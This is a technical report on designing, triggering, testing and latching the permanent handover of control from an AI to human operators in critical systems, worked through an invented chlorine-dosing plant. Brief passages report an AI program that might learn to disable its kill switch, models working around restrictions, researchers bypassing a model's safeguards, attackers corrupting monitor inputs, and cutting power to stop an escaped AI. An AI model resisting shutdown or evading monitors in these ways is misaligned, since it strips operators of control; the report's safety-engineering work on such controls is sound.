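# Permanent reversion to manual control in AI-assisted critical systems: design, failure, testing and certification

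## What a permanent reversion to manual control is

A permanent reversion to manual control transfers control of a machine or process from an artificial intelligence (AI) to people, and the people on duty cannot transfer it back. It matters most in critical systems, such as aircraft, railways, power grids, hospitals and water plants, where a fault can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. The kill switch is the device or procedure that ends the AI's control, whatever the AI is doing at the time. A trip is one activation of the kill switch, by a person or automatically. The reversion follows the trip, and a latch keeps the AI from regaining control after the cause of the trip has cleared.

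"Manual" operation means running the system without AI, though much of the older automation often keeps running. Operation is "fully manual" only when no automatic control remains. "Permanent", or irrevocable, means that the people operating the system at the time cannot reverse the change, not that it lasts forever. A reversion can be permanent for the length of a flight and end by the next morning, so the word is of little use unless the writer also states how long the AI stays out and who may restore it.

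### Stopping and handing over

When a worker sees a hand too near the die of a factory press, they can hit a red button, and the danger ends when the press stops. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for such buttons (ISO, 2006) defined the emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and is triggered by a single human action. The later edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), covers nearly all machines but excludes those "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk". ISO wrote these rules for ordinary machinery, but the exception fairly well describes the systems discussed here, such as aircraft, which cannot be made safer by stopping in the air.

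Some systems can be stopped, but not abruptly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which any bystander may halt, with a chemical plant, which nobody can simply switch off. The plant's running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff can still shut the plant down if they follow the right sequence. An aircraft cannot stop safely until it lands, and the users of a power grid or an intensive care ward could not tolerate a shutdown for long. In these cases, someone else has to take control when the AI's control ends.

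Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a safe shutdown as "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed ...". One could instead define shutdown as the point at which a system stops controlling its environment, but stopping this way could be extremely unsafe for a self-driving car or an aircraft. They therefore treat the handoff as the general case and plain shutdown as one form of it. Their test is demanding because it depends on the human as well as the machine. They also warn that a method that works between one car and one driver may fail in air traffic control, where several controllers must coordinate among themselves as they receive control.

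In this report, a reversion gives control to people, with or without simpler automation to help them. Critch and Krueger also allow a handoff to another AI system, and *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes passing critical tasks such as driving to "specialised risk-mitigating systems" after a shutdown.

Shutting down an AI without handing over its work can do as much harm as leaving a faulty AI in charge. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI that manages a city's electrical grid and shuts down because one person told it to; many people might suffer or die. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also warns that a threat may persist after a sudden shutdown because the system is inactive.

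The phrase "AI kill switch" is also used in a separate debate, which intensified in 2026, about shutting down AI models at the companies that develop or host them. A bill before the US Congress would require large developers to keep that ability. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, describe such switches at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre, and point out that the party able to act at a given level may not be the technology's developer. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on the contrast with a factory, where "one big switch" shuts off all the machines. The subject here is closer to the factory, since it concerns one installation whose operator can cut the link between the AI and the equipment. However, a model's withdrawal by its developer can also force a plant to revert to manual control.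 On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, a US export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, and the staged return ended only on 1 July. A plant that relied on one of those models would have had to revert for up to nineteen days, without anyone there having chosen it.

### An example: chlorine at a water plant

From here on, this report uses an invented water plant as its example. An AI reads the plant's sensors and sets a new target for the chlorine dose once a minute. It does not control the dosing equipment directly. A conventional controller, of a kind much older than machine learning, adjusts the equipment until the dose meets the target. Operators can also enter the target by hand instead of leaving it to the AI. A separate safety trip, with its own sensor, closes the dosing valve if the chlorine level gets too high. Engineers call this a safety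 instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic, and valves or breakers to bring a plant to a safe state without the normal controls.

The safety trip stops the dosing, no matter who chose the dose, whereas the kill switch removes the AI and leaves the dosing running. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the AI to raise the dose again and again. The safety trip ends the overdose by closing the valve, but the town keeps drawing water, and before long that water contains too little disinfectant. Someone must then reopen the valve with a sensible target. They need the reversion to be sure that the AI will not overwrite that target a minute later, because the safety trip does not remove the AI.

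The example also shows roughly how much work passes from the AI to the operator. An AI that acts once a minute sets 1,440 targets a day, while an operator who reviews the dose every hour sets 24. Whether 24 is enough depends on how fast the raw water changes, and plant staff need to know this before anyone presses the switch.

### What remains when the AI is gone

How hard a reversion is depends heavily on the AI's place in the system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. It distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Here it helps to divide active AI further by whether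 an ordinary controller stands between the AI and the equipment.

Losing an AI that only advises people leaves every control in place. At the water plant, such an AI would show a recommended dose on a screen, and the operators would carry on without it. Most of the uses that CISA lists for the plant floor are advisory or close to it, such as early warnings of equipment faults and maintenance forecasts. Losing the AI can still cause problems. CISA warns in the same guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

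Where the AI chooses setpoints, the targets that ordinary controllers then pursue, the controllers keep running after the reversion and people choose the setpoints instead. The invented water plant is of this type. A controller that receives no new setpoint may well keep pursuing the last one, which may be wrong if the AI was at fault. Removing the AI at the plant therefore does not by itself correct the dose. A person has to enter a new setpoint, or the design has to substitute a preset value at the moment of the trip.

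Reverting from an AI that drives equipment directly leaves operators with the least automation. With no controller between the AI and the valve, either a standby controller takes over or a person must work the valve from moment to moment. CISA urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance also calls for failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual". Reverting to traditional automation is possible only if the owner has kept it installed, maintained and tuned, and an owner who bought an AI to replace it may see little reason to do so.

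CISA also advises owners to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and to explain in their incident procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how long the AI should stay out of use.

### Four grades of permanence

A reversion can last a few seconds or outlast the equipment. The table sorts reversions by who can end them, because that is what distinguishes designs in practice.

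| Grade | The AI stays out until | Who can end the reversion | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable at once | the operator decides otherwise | the operator on duty | the operator removes the AI, checks a sensor and restores the AI ten minutes later |
| Latched for the run or flight | the run or flight is over | nobody during the run; afterwards, whoever carries out the normal start-up | the AI stays out until the next planned shutdown of the dosing line |
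| Latched until maintenance or re-approval | someone has examined the system and released it | a maintenance engineer, a safety manager or a regulator, but not the operator | an engineer finds the fault and the water regulator approves the AI's return |
| Physically irreversible | never, for that installation | nobody; the owner can only install a replacement | the switch destroys the AI's only link to the controller |

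The resettable grade is familiar from consumer products. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of design practices, describes an "AI mode switcher" that lets users turn the AI component on and off whenever they need to. One example is Baidu's Robobus, an autonomous minibus whose attendant can return it to manual driving by braking. The catalogue likens the mode switcher to a kill switch, which is a fair comparison for the immediate effect, but the same user can turn the AI back on a moment later.

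A design with only a latch still belongs to this grade. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 standard, an emergency stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* sets much the same rule for AI applications that need strong protection. Their stop function must take priority over all other functions, remain active until reset, and accept a reset only on explicit confirmation. These rules guard against accidental or automatic return. But if the operator who pressed the button may also confirm the reset, the reversion lasts only as long as that operator wishes.

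The logic of the machinery rule carries over quite well to learned systems, but the circumstances differ. A stopped press can stand idle while people argue about whether to reset it, whereas the water plant has to keep dosing. Each step down the table therefore gives more protection against a hasty return to automatic control but adds hours of manual operation.

The other three grades count as irrevocable, but each definition has a weakness. "The rest of the run" is clear for a flight, which ends on the ground. A water plant may run for years, so the reversion could be almost permanent there, or very short if a quick restart of the control computer counts as a new run. Re-approval depends on someone having the authority and the criteria to grant it, and none of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contains a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. Physical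 irreversibility applies only to the device, so the owner of a plant that has burned out its AI's connection can buy a replacement.

### The states and the missing arrow

Engineers usually describe this behaviour as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A reversion needs four states, and the transitions between them form a loop.

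| Arrow | From | To | What happens at the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | AI control | transition | an operator or an automatic trigger activates the kill switch |
| Takeover | transition | manual, latch set | the AI can no longer set targets, and an operator has entered a dose and is watching it |
| Reset | manual, latch set | manual, latch released | someone deliberately releases the latch; the operator still sets the dose |
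| Re-engagement | manual, latch released | AI control | by a separate decision, the AI receives control of the targets again |

In an irrevocable design, operators cannot reset the system. The design needs no separate block on re-engagement, because re-engagement can start only after a reset. If the design latches for the run, a reset becomes possible again when the run ends. If it requires maintenance or re-approval, a reset is possible throughout, but only by someone outside the control room. Only a physically irreversible design removes the reset entirely. A design with a latch, even a resettable one, must not switch directly from manual operation back to AI control by itself once the sensor readings look normal again.

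Separating reset from re-engagement has a long precedent in machinery. A diagram in ISO (1996) shows the start of an emergency stop, its reset, and the point at which the machine can restart as distinct steps. The gap between reset and restart lets people look around before anything moves. With an AI, people have more to check, because it may return to a process that they changed while it was disengaged.

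*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a temporary reversion, in which the AI later regains control. A kill switch halts a robot and lets a person steer it remotely. Meanwhile, the learning program runs in a simulated world, where it keeps collecting its reward (the score it learns to maximise) and so never learns to disable the switch. Before the learning program regains control, a frozen copy of it drives the real robot to a state with the highest reward seen so far. The paper also reports the effect of ordinary interruptions in a small grid-world simulation. A trained program scored 9,967 points in a trial without interruptions and 5,655 when a simulated human began using the switch after training, because each interruption left the program away from its task. These results are weak evidence about real plants, but they show that interruptions can lower performance even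 when the AI always regains control.

Without the reset arrow, the operators also cannot undo a spurious trip, which is one that occurs while the AI is working properly. It commits them to the same period of manual operation as a justified trip. At the water plant, a single bad reading from a cheap sensor could force the operators to dose by hand for weeks.

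## How the reversion is triggered

A reversion can start in four ways. An operator presses the switch, a monitor detects a reading outside its limits, a watchdog timer runs out because an expected signal has stopped, or the AI's supplier or a government withdraws the service. The table describes each trigger at the invented water plant, where the AI sends one chlorine target a minute.

| Trigger | What goes in | How fast it acts | How it misses a fault | How it trips needlessly |
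|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | screens, alarms, laboratory samples, phone calls | seconds to press, but minutes or hours to decide | nobody is looking, or the operator hesitates | the operator misreads a display or presses by accident |
| Monitor | sensor readings, and the AI's inputs and targets | from one reading to several minutes | every monitored quantity looks normal | a sensor fails, or the water is unusual but harmless |
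| Watchdog | a regular signal from the AI | as long as its timer runs, for example three minutes | the targets arrive on time but are wrong | the network drops messages |
| Withdrawal | a decision by the supplier or a government | at once, perhaps without notice | the supplier does not know of the fault, or the plant runs its own copy of the model | the reason has nothing to do with the plant |

The operator is often the slowest trigger at the plant itself. If an operator deliberates for half an hour, the AI sends thirty more targets in that time. But an operator can act on evidence no designer planned for, such as a smell of chlorine or a call from a hospital.

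The simplest monitor compares one reading with a fixed limit. A monitor can also compare two sensors that measure the same thing, as Boeing's revised 737 MAX software does, and trip when they disagree. If two chlorine meters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. The monitor also needs its own sensors, because a faulty meter shared with the AI would give both the same wrong reading.

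A watchdog checks only that the AI is still sending, and its designer has to decide how long a gap to allow. Suppose the plant's network loses one message in a thousand at random. The AI sends one target a minute, or 1,440 a day, so a watchdog that trips on the first missing target would trip about 1.4 times a day. One that waits for three missing targets in a row would trip by chance about once in 1,900 years. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so chance trips would be much more frequent than that, and the longer wait leaves the dose at its last target for three minutes. Timing the arrival of fresh targets is safer, because a watchdog can miss a complete stall if its signal comes from a part of the program that keeps running after the dose calculation has frozen.

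### When the service disappears

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 shows how little warning a user may get. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June and did not give details of the security concern. The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. A set of US organisations regained access to one of the two models after the government approved this on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

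The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. At a plant that used the model to choose chlorine doses, the order would have caused a spurious trip, since nothing about the dosing had changed. Nobody at the plant could have reset it, because the supplier and the government would in effect have controlled the reset.

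Other models could become unavailable in similar ways. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although that request concerned a new release. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) points out that it is unclear who would activate the kill switch under the US proposals and what it would shut off. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for such a shutdown.

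At the plant, a withdrawal would probably appear as an error message or no response, which a watchdog can catch. A substitution is harder to detect. When Fable 5's safety filters block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends it to an older model. A dosing request is unlikely to set off a filter for cyberattacks, but the company accepts that the filters also block harmless requests. Plant software that ignored the notice would keep receiving targets on time, from a model that nobody had tested on that plant.

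### What a monitor can check in a learned system

An ordinary controller follows rules that an engineer can write down, so a monitor can check whether it obeys them. A learned system has no such list of rules. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the available checks by where they look:

- **Operating conditions.** The monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions its designers intended. At the water plant these might be a range of river temperatures and flow rates. Such checks usually consist of fixed rules, which makes them easier to verify and certify.
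- **Inputs unlike the training data.** The monitor compares new inputs with the data from which the AI learned. A flood might produce a mixture of readings that never occurred in the training data, even if each reading is within its normal range.
- **The model's own behaviour.** The monitor looks at the model's internal values or outputs. Dose targets that swing up and down every few minutes would count as a warning, as would a target above the permitted limit.

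A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of developers who choose the training settings with the best overall score but get a model that has not learned one particular traffic sign. A monitor would not necessarily flag an image of that sign as unusual. Similarly, the water plant's AI might never have learned that warm water with a lot of algae needs extra chlorine. Its targets would then be too low, even though they were steady, moderate and on time. An independent measurement of the treated water could reveal the error, but a check on the AI's inputs and outputs would not.

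The model's confidence is also an unreliable trigger for reversion. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs instead test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction. An unfamiliar input can produce ordinary features and a confident answer, so these detectors make some errors that cannot be eliminated. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that guard models, which screen a language model's behaviour for harm, generalised poorly to unfamiliar failures such as deception. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs caught some of the failures that the guard models missed, and adding these detectors helped more than making the guard models larger.

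### How often the monitors are right

Dario and colleagues tested their three kinds of monitor on a program that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the program had not seen in training, and the program made an error on 20.2% of them. Together, the monitors rejected about 48% of the images with errors and about 39% of the images that the program had handled correctly. The researchers concluded that this loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

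The second experiment added blur, fog, noise and other defects to the images. Under even the mildest noise, the input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image, including the 68% that the program still got right. The monitor correctly detected that the images were unusual, but this was a poor guide to whether the program would get them right.

A more recent monitor did considerably better. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied four learned policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Their monitor tracks which objects in the image most influence the robot's next movement. It compares the sequence of these objects with one from a successful run and stops the robot if the difference stays large for three seconds. They tested it on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 130 reworded instructions for each policy.

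| Policy | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped needlessly | Median time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

In most of the failures the monitor didn't catch, the robot was directed at the right object but physically missed it, so the monitor detected nothing abnormal. A simpler monitor based on the policy's uncertainty caught only 15% of OpenVLA's failures. The results come from simulation, and some of the groups are small. The method also needs a successful run for comparison, which is easier to supply for a twenty-second kitchen task than for a water plant that runs for years.

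At a false-stop rate of 4% per task, a robot that performed twenty-second tasks back to back would stop needlessly about seven times an hour. Likewise, a water-plant monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per target would raise about fourteen false alarms a day. Limiting the monitor to one spurious trip in ten years would require a rate of no more than one false alarm in about five million targets.

Designers therefore need to limit false alarms over a whole run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* for a learned mathematical certificate meant to show that a system will stay out of unsafe states. Their monitor collects evidence that the certificate no longer holds, and its false-alarm limit covers the whole episode, no matter when the monitor stops it. The monitor can be set to trip less readily early in an episode, but it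 may then take longer to detect an early fault. Because it does not directly predict that the system will become unsafe, it may also trip well before any danger or when there is none.

### Where to set the threshold

How much evidence should be enough to trip? Let p be the probability that the AI is faulty, given everything known at that moment. Let C be the cost of a needless reversion, and M the net harm of leaving a faulty AI in control, which is the harm it would do minus the cost of reverting in that case. Tripping wastes C if the AI is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Leaving the AI in control has an expected cost of p × M. Tripping is the better choice when

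p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + M).

With M = 100 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%. Permanence may raise C to 10, because a false alarm leads to weeks of manual dosing instead of ten minutes. The threshold then rises to 10/110, or 9.1%. Permanence can also change M, because it keeps a faulty AI from returning early but prolongs manual operation after a justified trip.

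A low threshold makes sense where a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and a user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from the older model. Water plant operators who trigger a permanent reversion by mistake have no such easy substitute.

An alarm alone does not determine p, which also depends on how often the AI fails. If the AI failed in one run out of a thousand, the OpenVLA figures above imply that the monitor would catch about 87 of the 100 failures in 100,000 runs. It would also stop about 4,800 of the 99,900 good runs, so only 1.8% of its alarms would be genuine. That is enough to justify a trip at the 1.0% threshold but far too little at 9.1%, so a monitor that is good enough for a resettable switch may be unsuitable for a permanent one.

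### Voting between channels

One remedy is to install several monitoring channels and require a certain number of them to agree. Suppose each channel misses 1% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free cases, and that the channels err independently.

| Arrangement | Trips when | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | it alarms | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | either channel alarms | 0.01% | 1.99% |
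| Two-out-of-two | both channels alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two channels alarm | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A one-out-of-two arrangement misses a fault only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. It gives a false alarm if either channel does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A two-out-of-two arrangement has the reverse rates, missing 1.99% of faults and giving false alarms 0.01% of the time. A two-out-of-three arrangement errs when at least two channels err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

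For a permanent switch, the third channel makes a large difference. If the AI is faulty in one case in a thousand, an alarm from a single channel means a 9.0% chance of a real fault, just under the 9.1% threshold. When two of three channels alarm, the chance is about 77%. However, the plant needs a rule for when one channel is out for repair, because the other two must then work as one of the two-channel arrangements and will have its weakness.

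These figures depend heavily on the channels missing faults independently. Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three channels at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply or a fault that none of them can detect. The two-out-of-three arrangement would then miss about 0.12% of faults, four times the figure in the table. Three copies of the same learned monitor would probably share far more than a tenth of their errors.

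Monitors that check different things may fail more independently. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, any one of the three monitors could reject an image. If the monitors had been independent, their individual rejection rates imply that together they would have rejected about 51% of the images with errors and 40% of the others. They actually rejected 48% and 39%. But these were ordinary test images, and an attacker could make the monitors fail together. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for imperfect monitors assume either no errors or random ones, which is false if someone deliberately corrupts the monitor's inputs. Multiplying two 1% failure rates therefore does not give the joint failure rate when an attacker can falsify every channel.

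### Why people hesitate to press

If a needless reversion does ten times as much harm, it is reasonable for an operator to hesitate and want stronger evidence before pressing. The formula above also leaves out one reason to wait, because it treats the decision as a single choice, while a real operator can look again in a minute. Waiting is more attractive when the press cannot be undone, but a faulty AI keeps changing the dose in the meantime.

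Fear of blame can raise the operator's threshold above the plant's. Suppose C is 10 and M is 100 for the plant, but the operator also expects a false alarm to bring personal consequences that weigh another 20. The operator's threshold is then 30/130, or 23%. Even well-trained operators who judge the evidence correctly would press late in this situation.

Evidence from older systems suggests that this danger is real but does not measure its size. After the North American blackout of August 2003, investigators concluded that operators in Ohio might have prevented the collapse by deliberately cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron early enough. Nobody did, but failed alarm software had hidden much of the problem from the operators, so reluctance explains at most part of the inaction. Still, the US-Canadian task force recommended shielding operators from liability or retaliation if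 they cut off customers under approved guidelines. In a later progress report, published by the US Department of Energy, it made government authorities in both countries responsible for this recommendation. Because cutting off customers is reversible, operators would probably hesitate at least as much over a permanent switch.

A military pilot's ejection is a closer match because it can't be undone, although it abandons the aircraft instead of handing over control. In September 2023, a US Marine Corps pilot ejected from an F-35B while trying to land in heavy rain, after the main displays and communications had cut out. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft flew on for 11 minutes and 21 seconds. Investigators called the ejection a pilot error. They also found that the pilot had followed proper procedures and had not been derelict, but the pilot still lost command of a unit, according to Marine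 Corps Times' *Marine pilot loses command after ejecting from F-35B that kept flying* (2024). Other pilots could easily conclude that delaying an ejection is safer for their careers.

The usual reply is that organisations can reduce the delay by setting the triggers in advance and protecting people who follow them. The F-35B pilot had such a trigger. Code7700's *Case Study F-35 16-9591* recounts that the flight manual told pilots to eject if the aircraft was out of control below 6,000 feet. The manual counted any failure to "respond properly to pilot inputs" as loss of control, a definition the investigators found too broad. The rule probably sped up the decision without making it correct, and following it did not protect the pilot afterwards.

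A water plant that wants operators to press promptly should therefore give them a specific rule, such as pressing when two laboratory samples in a row fall outside a stated chlorine range while the AI is in control, rather than "press if the AI behaves abnormally". It could also promise in writing not to punish anyone who follows the rule. Making the same rule automatic would remove the hesitation, but no one would be there to question a contaminated sample before the trip, and a false alarm would do just as much harm.

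## How the AI's control is removed

At the water plant, the AI's computer sends each chlorine target over the plant network to the conventional controller, which adjusts the dosing valve. A trip has to break this path before the controller, because a break after it would also remove the ordinary control that the operators still need. The switch can cut the computer's power, open a contact in the cable, revoke the AI's permission to connect, or set a flag that makes the controller's software ignore the AI. The times below are rough figures for a small plant.

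| Method | How fast it acts | What it relies on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | about a second | a breaker on every supply to the computer | a battery or generator keeps the computer running |
| Opening a hard-wired contact | well under a second | a relay and its wiring | the contact sticks, or a second cable bypasses it |
| Revoking credentials or network access | seconds to hours | the network and the service that checks identities | the receiving system still accepts an old credential, or the AI has another route |
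| Setting a software flag | usually under a second | the controller's own software | a programming error, or another program clears the flag |

Cutting the mains power may not stop the AI, because important computers usually have a second supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting electricity to a data centre, and cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. The water plant's staff have their own breaker, but it must sit between the backup battery and the computer. If the supplier runs the AI in its own data centre, the plant has no breaker to open. Cutting power also stops every other program on the machine, which may include the operators' screens.

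A hard-wired contact does not depend on software, but it is a mechanical part that may sit unused for months. On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey ordered a shutdown because the water level in a steam generator was too low. Opening either of two breakers would have shut the reactor down, but both stuck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) reports that operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The automatic signal went only to one release device in each breaker, while the manual signal also went to a second coil, which worked.

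Both breakers had already failed three days earlier, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, which attributes the failures to wear from improper maintenance. That time, the operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so at first nobody could tell which had opened the breakers. The NRC then required reactors of this type to send the automatic signal to the second coil as well, and plants to test the different release devices separately. Salem's breakers were not part of an AI system, but a relay that isolates an AI can stick for the same reasons.

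Revoking credentials is often the slowest method. A program usually proves its identity with an access token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the receiving server checks the token without contacting the issuer again, so a cancelled token can keep working until it expires. Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default, long enough for the water plant's AI to send 60 more targets. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a faster method, in which the issuer notifies the server of a cancellation, normally almost at once but sometimes up to 15 minutes later. Tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, so if the notice never arrived, the AI could send up to 1,680 more targets.

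These figures come from services such as email, and a plant's own login system may be faster or slower. The faster arrangement originally served human users, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses its use for software accounts, the kind an AI would have. Microsoft tried shortening the life of every pass and found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. If passes at the water plant lasted five minutes, any longer outage of the login service would cause a spurious trip.

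A software flag is fast and cheap, and it leaves the AI running so engineers can examine it. But it is the least independent of the four, because the same controller software has to receive the AI's targets and reject them. If the AI's account can write to the part of memory that holds the flag, the AI can end the reversion by accident. A wired input from the button avoids this, as long as no network message can override it.

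The water plant could sensibly set the flag and open a contact at the same time, then revoke the credentials once the dose is under control. But as with the monitoring channels, a second method adds little if one fault can disable both. Missed maintenance could cause two contacts to stick, for example. A contact and a flag have less in common, but they could still share the button, its cable or its power supply.

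### Why the AI must not carry out its own removal

Some designs send the AI a command to stop and wait for it to comply. A frozen program cannot act on the command, and an attacker who controls the program can discard the command. An AI that is working normally may also fail to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions, though with minimal real-world impact. The button's signal should therefore reach the contact or the controller without passing through the AI or any program the AI can change.

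A message from the AI that it has stopped sending targets is poor evidence that it has stopped, because the fault that caused the trip may also affect the message. The controller can show which source its current target came from, and an auxiliary contact on the relay can show whether the relay has opened.

Asking the AI to stop first still has some value, because it might finish writing its records or hand over a summary of what it was doing. A designer can allow five seconds for this, then make the cut whatever the AI has replied. A five-second delay is harmless at the water plant, where the AI sends one target a minute, but not for an AI that moves a valve or an aircraft's control surface many times a second.

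### The last command

After the AI's control is cut, the controller can hold the AI's last target, ramp to a default over several minutes, or switch immediately to a setting the plant's staff have chosen as safe. For many machines the safe setting is obvious, such as a closed fuel valve. Chlorine dosing has no obvious safe setting, because a dose of zero leaves the water without disinfectant and a very high dose is harmful.

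Suppose the plant treats 10,000 litres of water a minute and normally needs 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. In the first case, a faulty sensor has led the AI to raise the target to 4, and an operator trips the switch. In the second, the AI was right to raise the target to 4 because a storm had muddied the river, and the trip is spurious. In both cases, the operator needs half an hour to test the water and choose a new target. The table shows how much too much or too little chlorine the plant would add during that half hour.

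| What the controller does | AI was wrong (2 is correct) | AI was right (4 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the target at 4 | 600 g too much | correct |
| Ramps steadily to 2 over ten minutes | 100 g too much | 500 g too little |
| Goes to 3 at once | 300 g too much | 300 g too little |

If the AI was wrong, holding adds 2 milligrams too much to each litre, or 20 grams a minute. The ramp averages half that excess for ten minutes and then reaches the correct dose. If the AI was right, the ramp creates a shortage that grows to 20 grams a minute over ten minutes and stays there for the remaining twenty. The compromise value of 3 is never correct, but it has the smallest worst-case error. It also does better than the ramp when the trip was justified and the operator responds quickly. After five minutes it has added 50 grams too much, compared with 75 for the ramp and 100 for holding.

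The cause of the trip can help in choosing a rule. If an operator or a monitor has rejected the AI's targets, the last one is suspect and holding it makes little sense. If the supplier has withdrawn the service, the last target was probably sound, and holding it for a few minutes is reasonable. A controller could apply a different rule to each trigger, but there would be more software to test. The plant also has to decide whether too much or too little chlorine is worse, which it cannot determine from the grams in the table.

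Three details can defeat whichever rule the designers choose. The AI may send a schedule of targets for the next hour so that dosing can continue through a network fault. Unless the trip also deletes this schedule, the controller will keep following it after the AI is cut off. The screen where operators enter a target by hand may still contain a number from months ago. Engineers usually prevent a sudden jump to that number by making the manual setting follow the automatic one, but then any error in the AI's last target carries over into manual control.

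Finally, the controller must detect that the line is dead. If it reads a missing signal as zero, it will stop the chlorine. Many industrial sensors and controllers avoid this by using 4 milliamps to mean zero and 20 to mean the maximum, so that no current at all can only mean a fault. Digital messages need an equivalent, such as a flag that shows whether the value is valid.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

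The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, to its two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One supplied the main computer, and the other ran as a backup. Both shut themselves down, and the main computer misread what one of them sent next. The rocket used conventional software with no learned component, and it had no crew who could take over.

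Both units were still running a routine that aligned them before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed no longer fit in the 16 bits the software allowed for it. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor.

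The backup shut down first, about 30 seconds after lift-off. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

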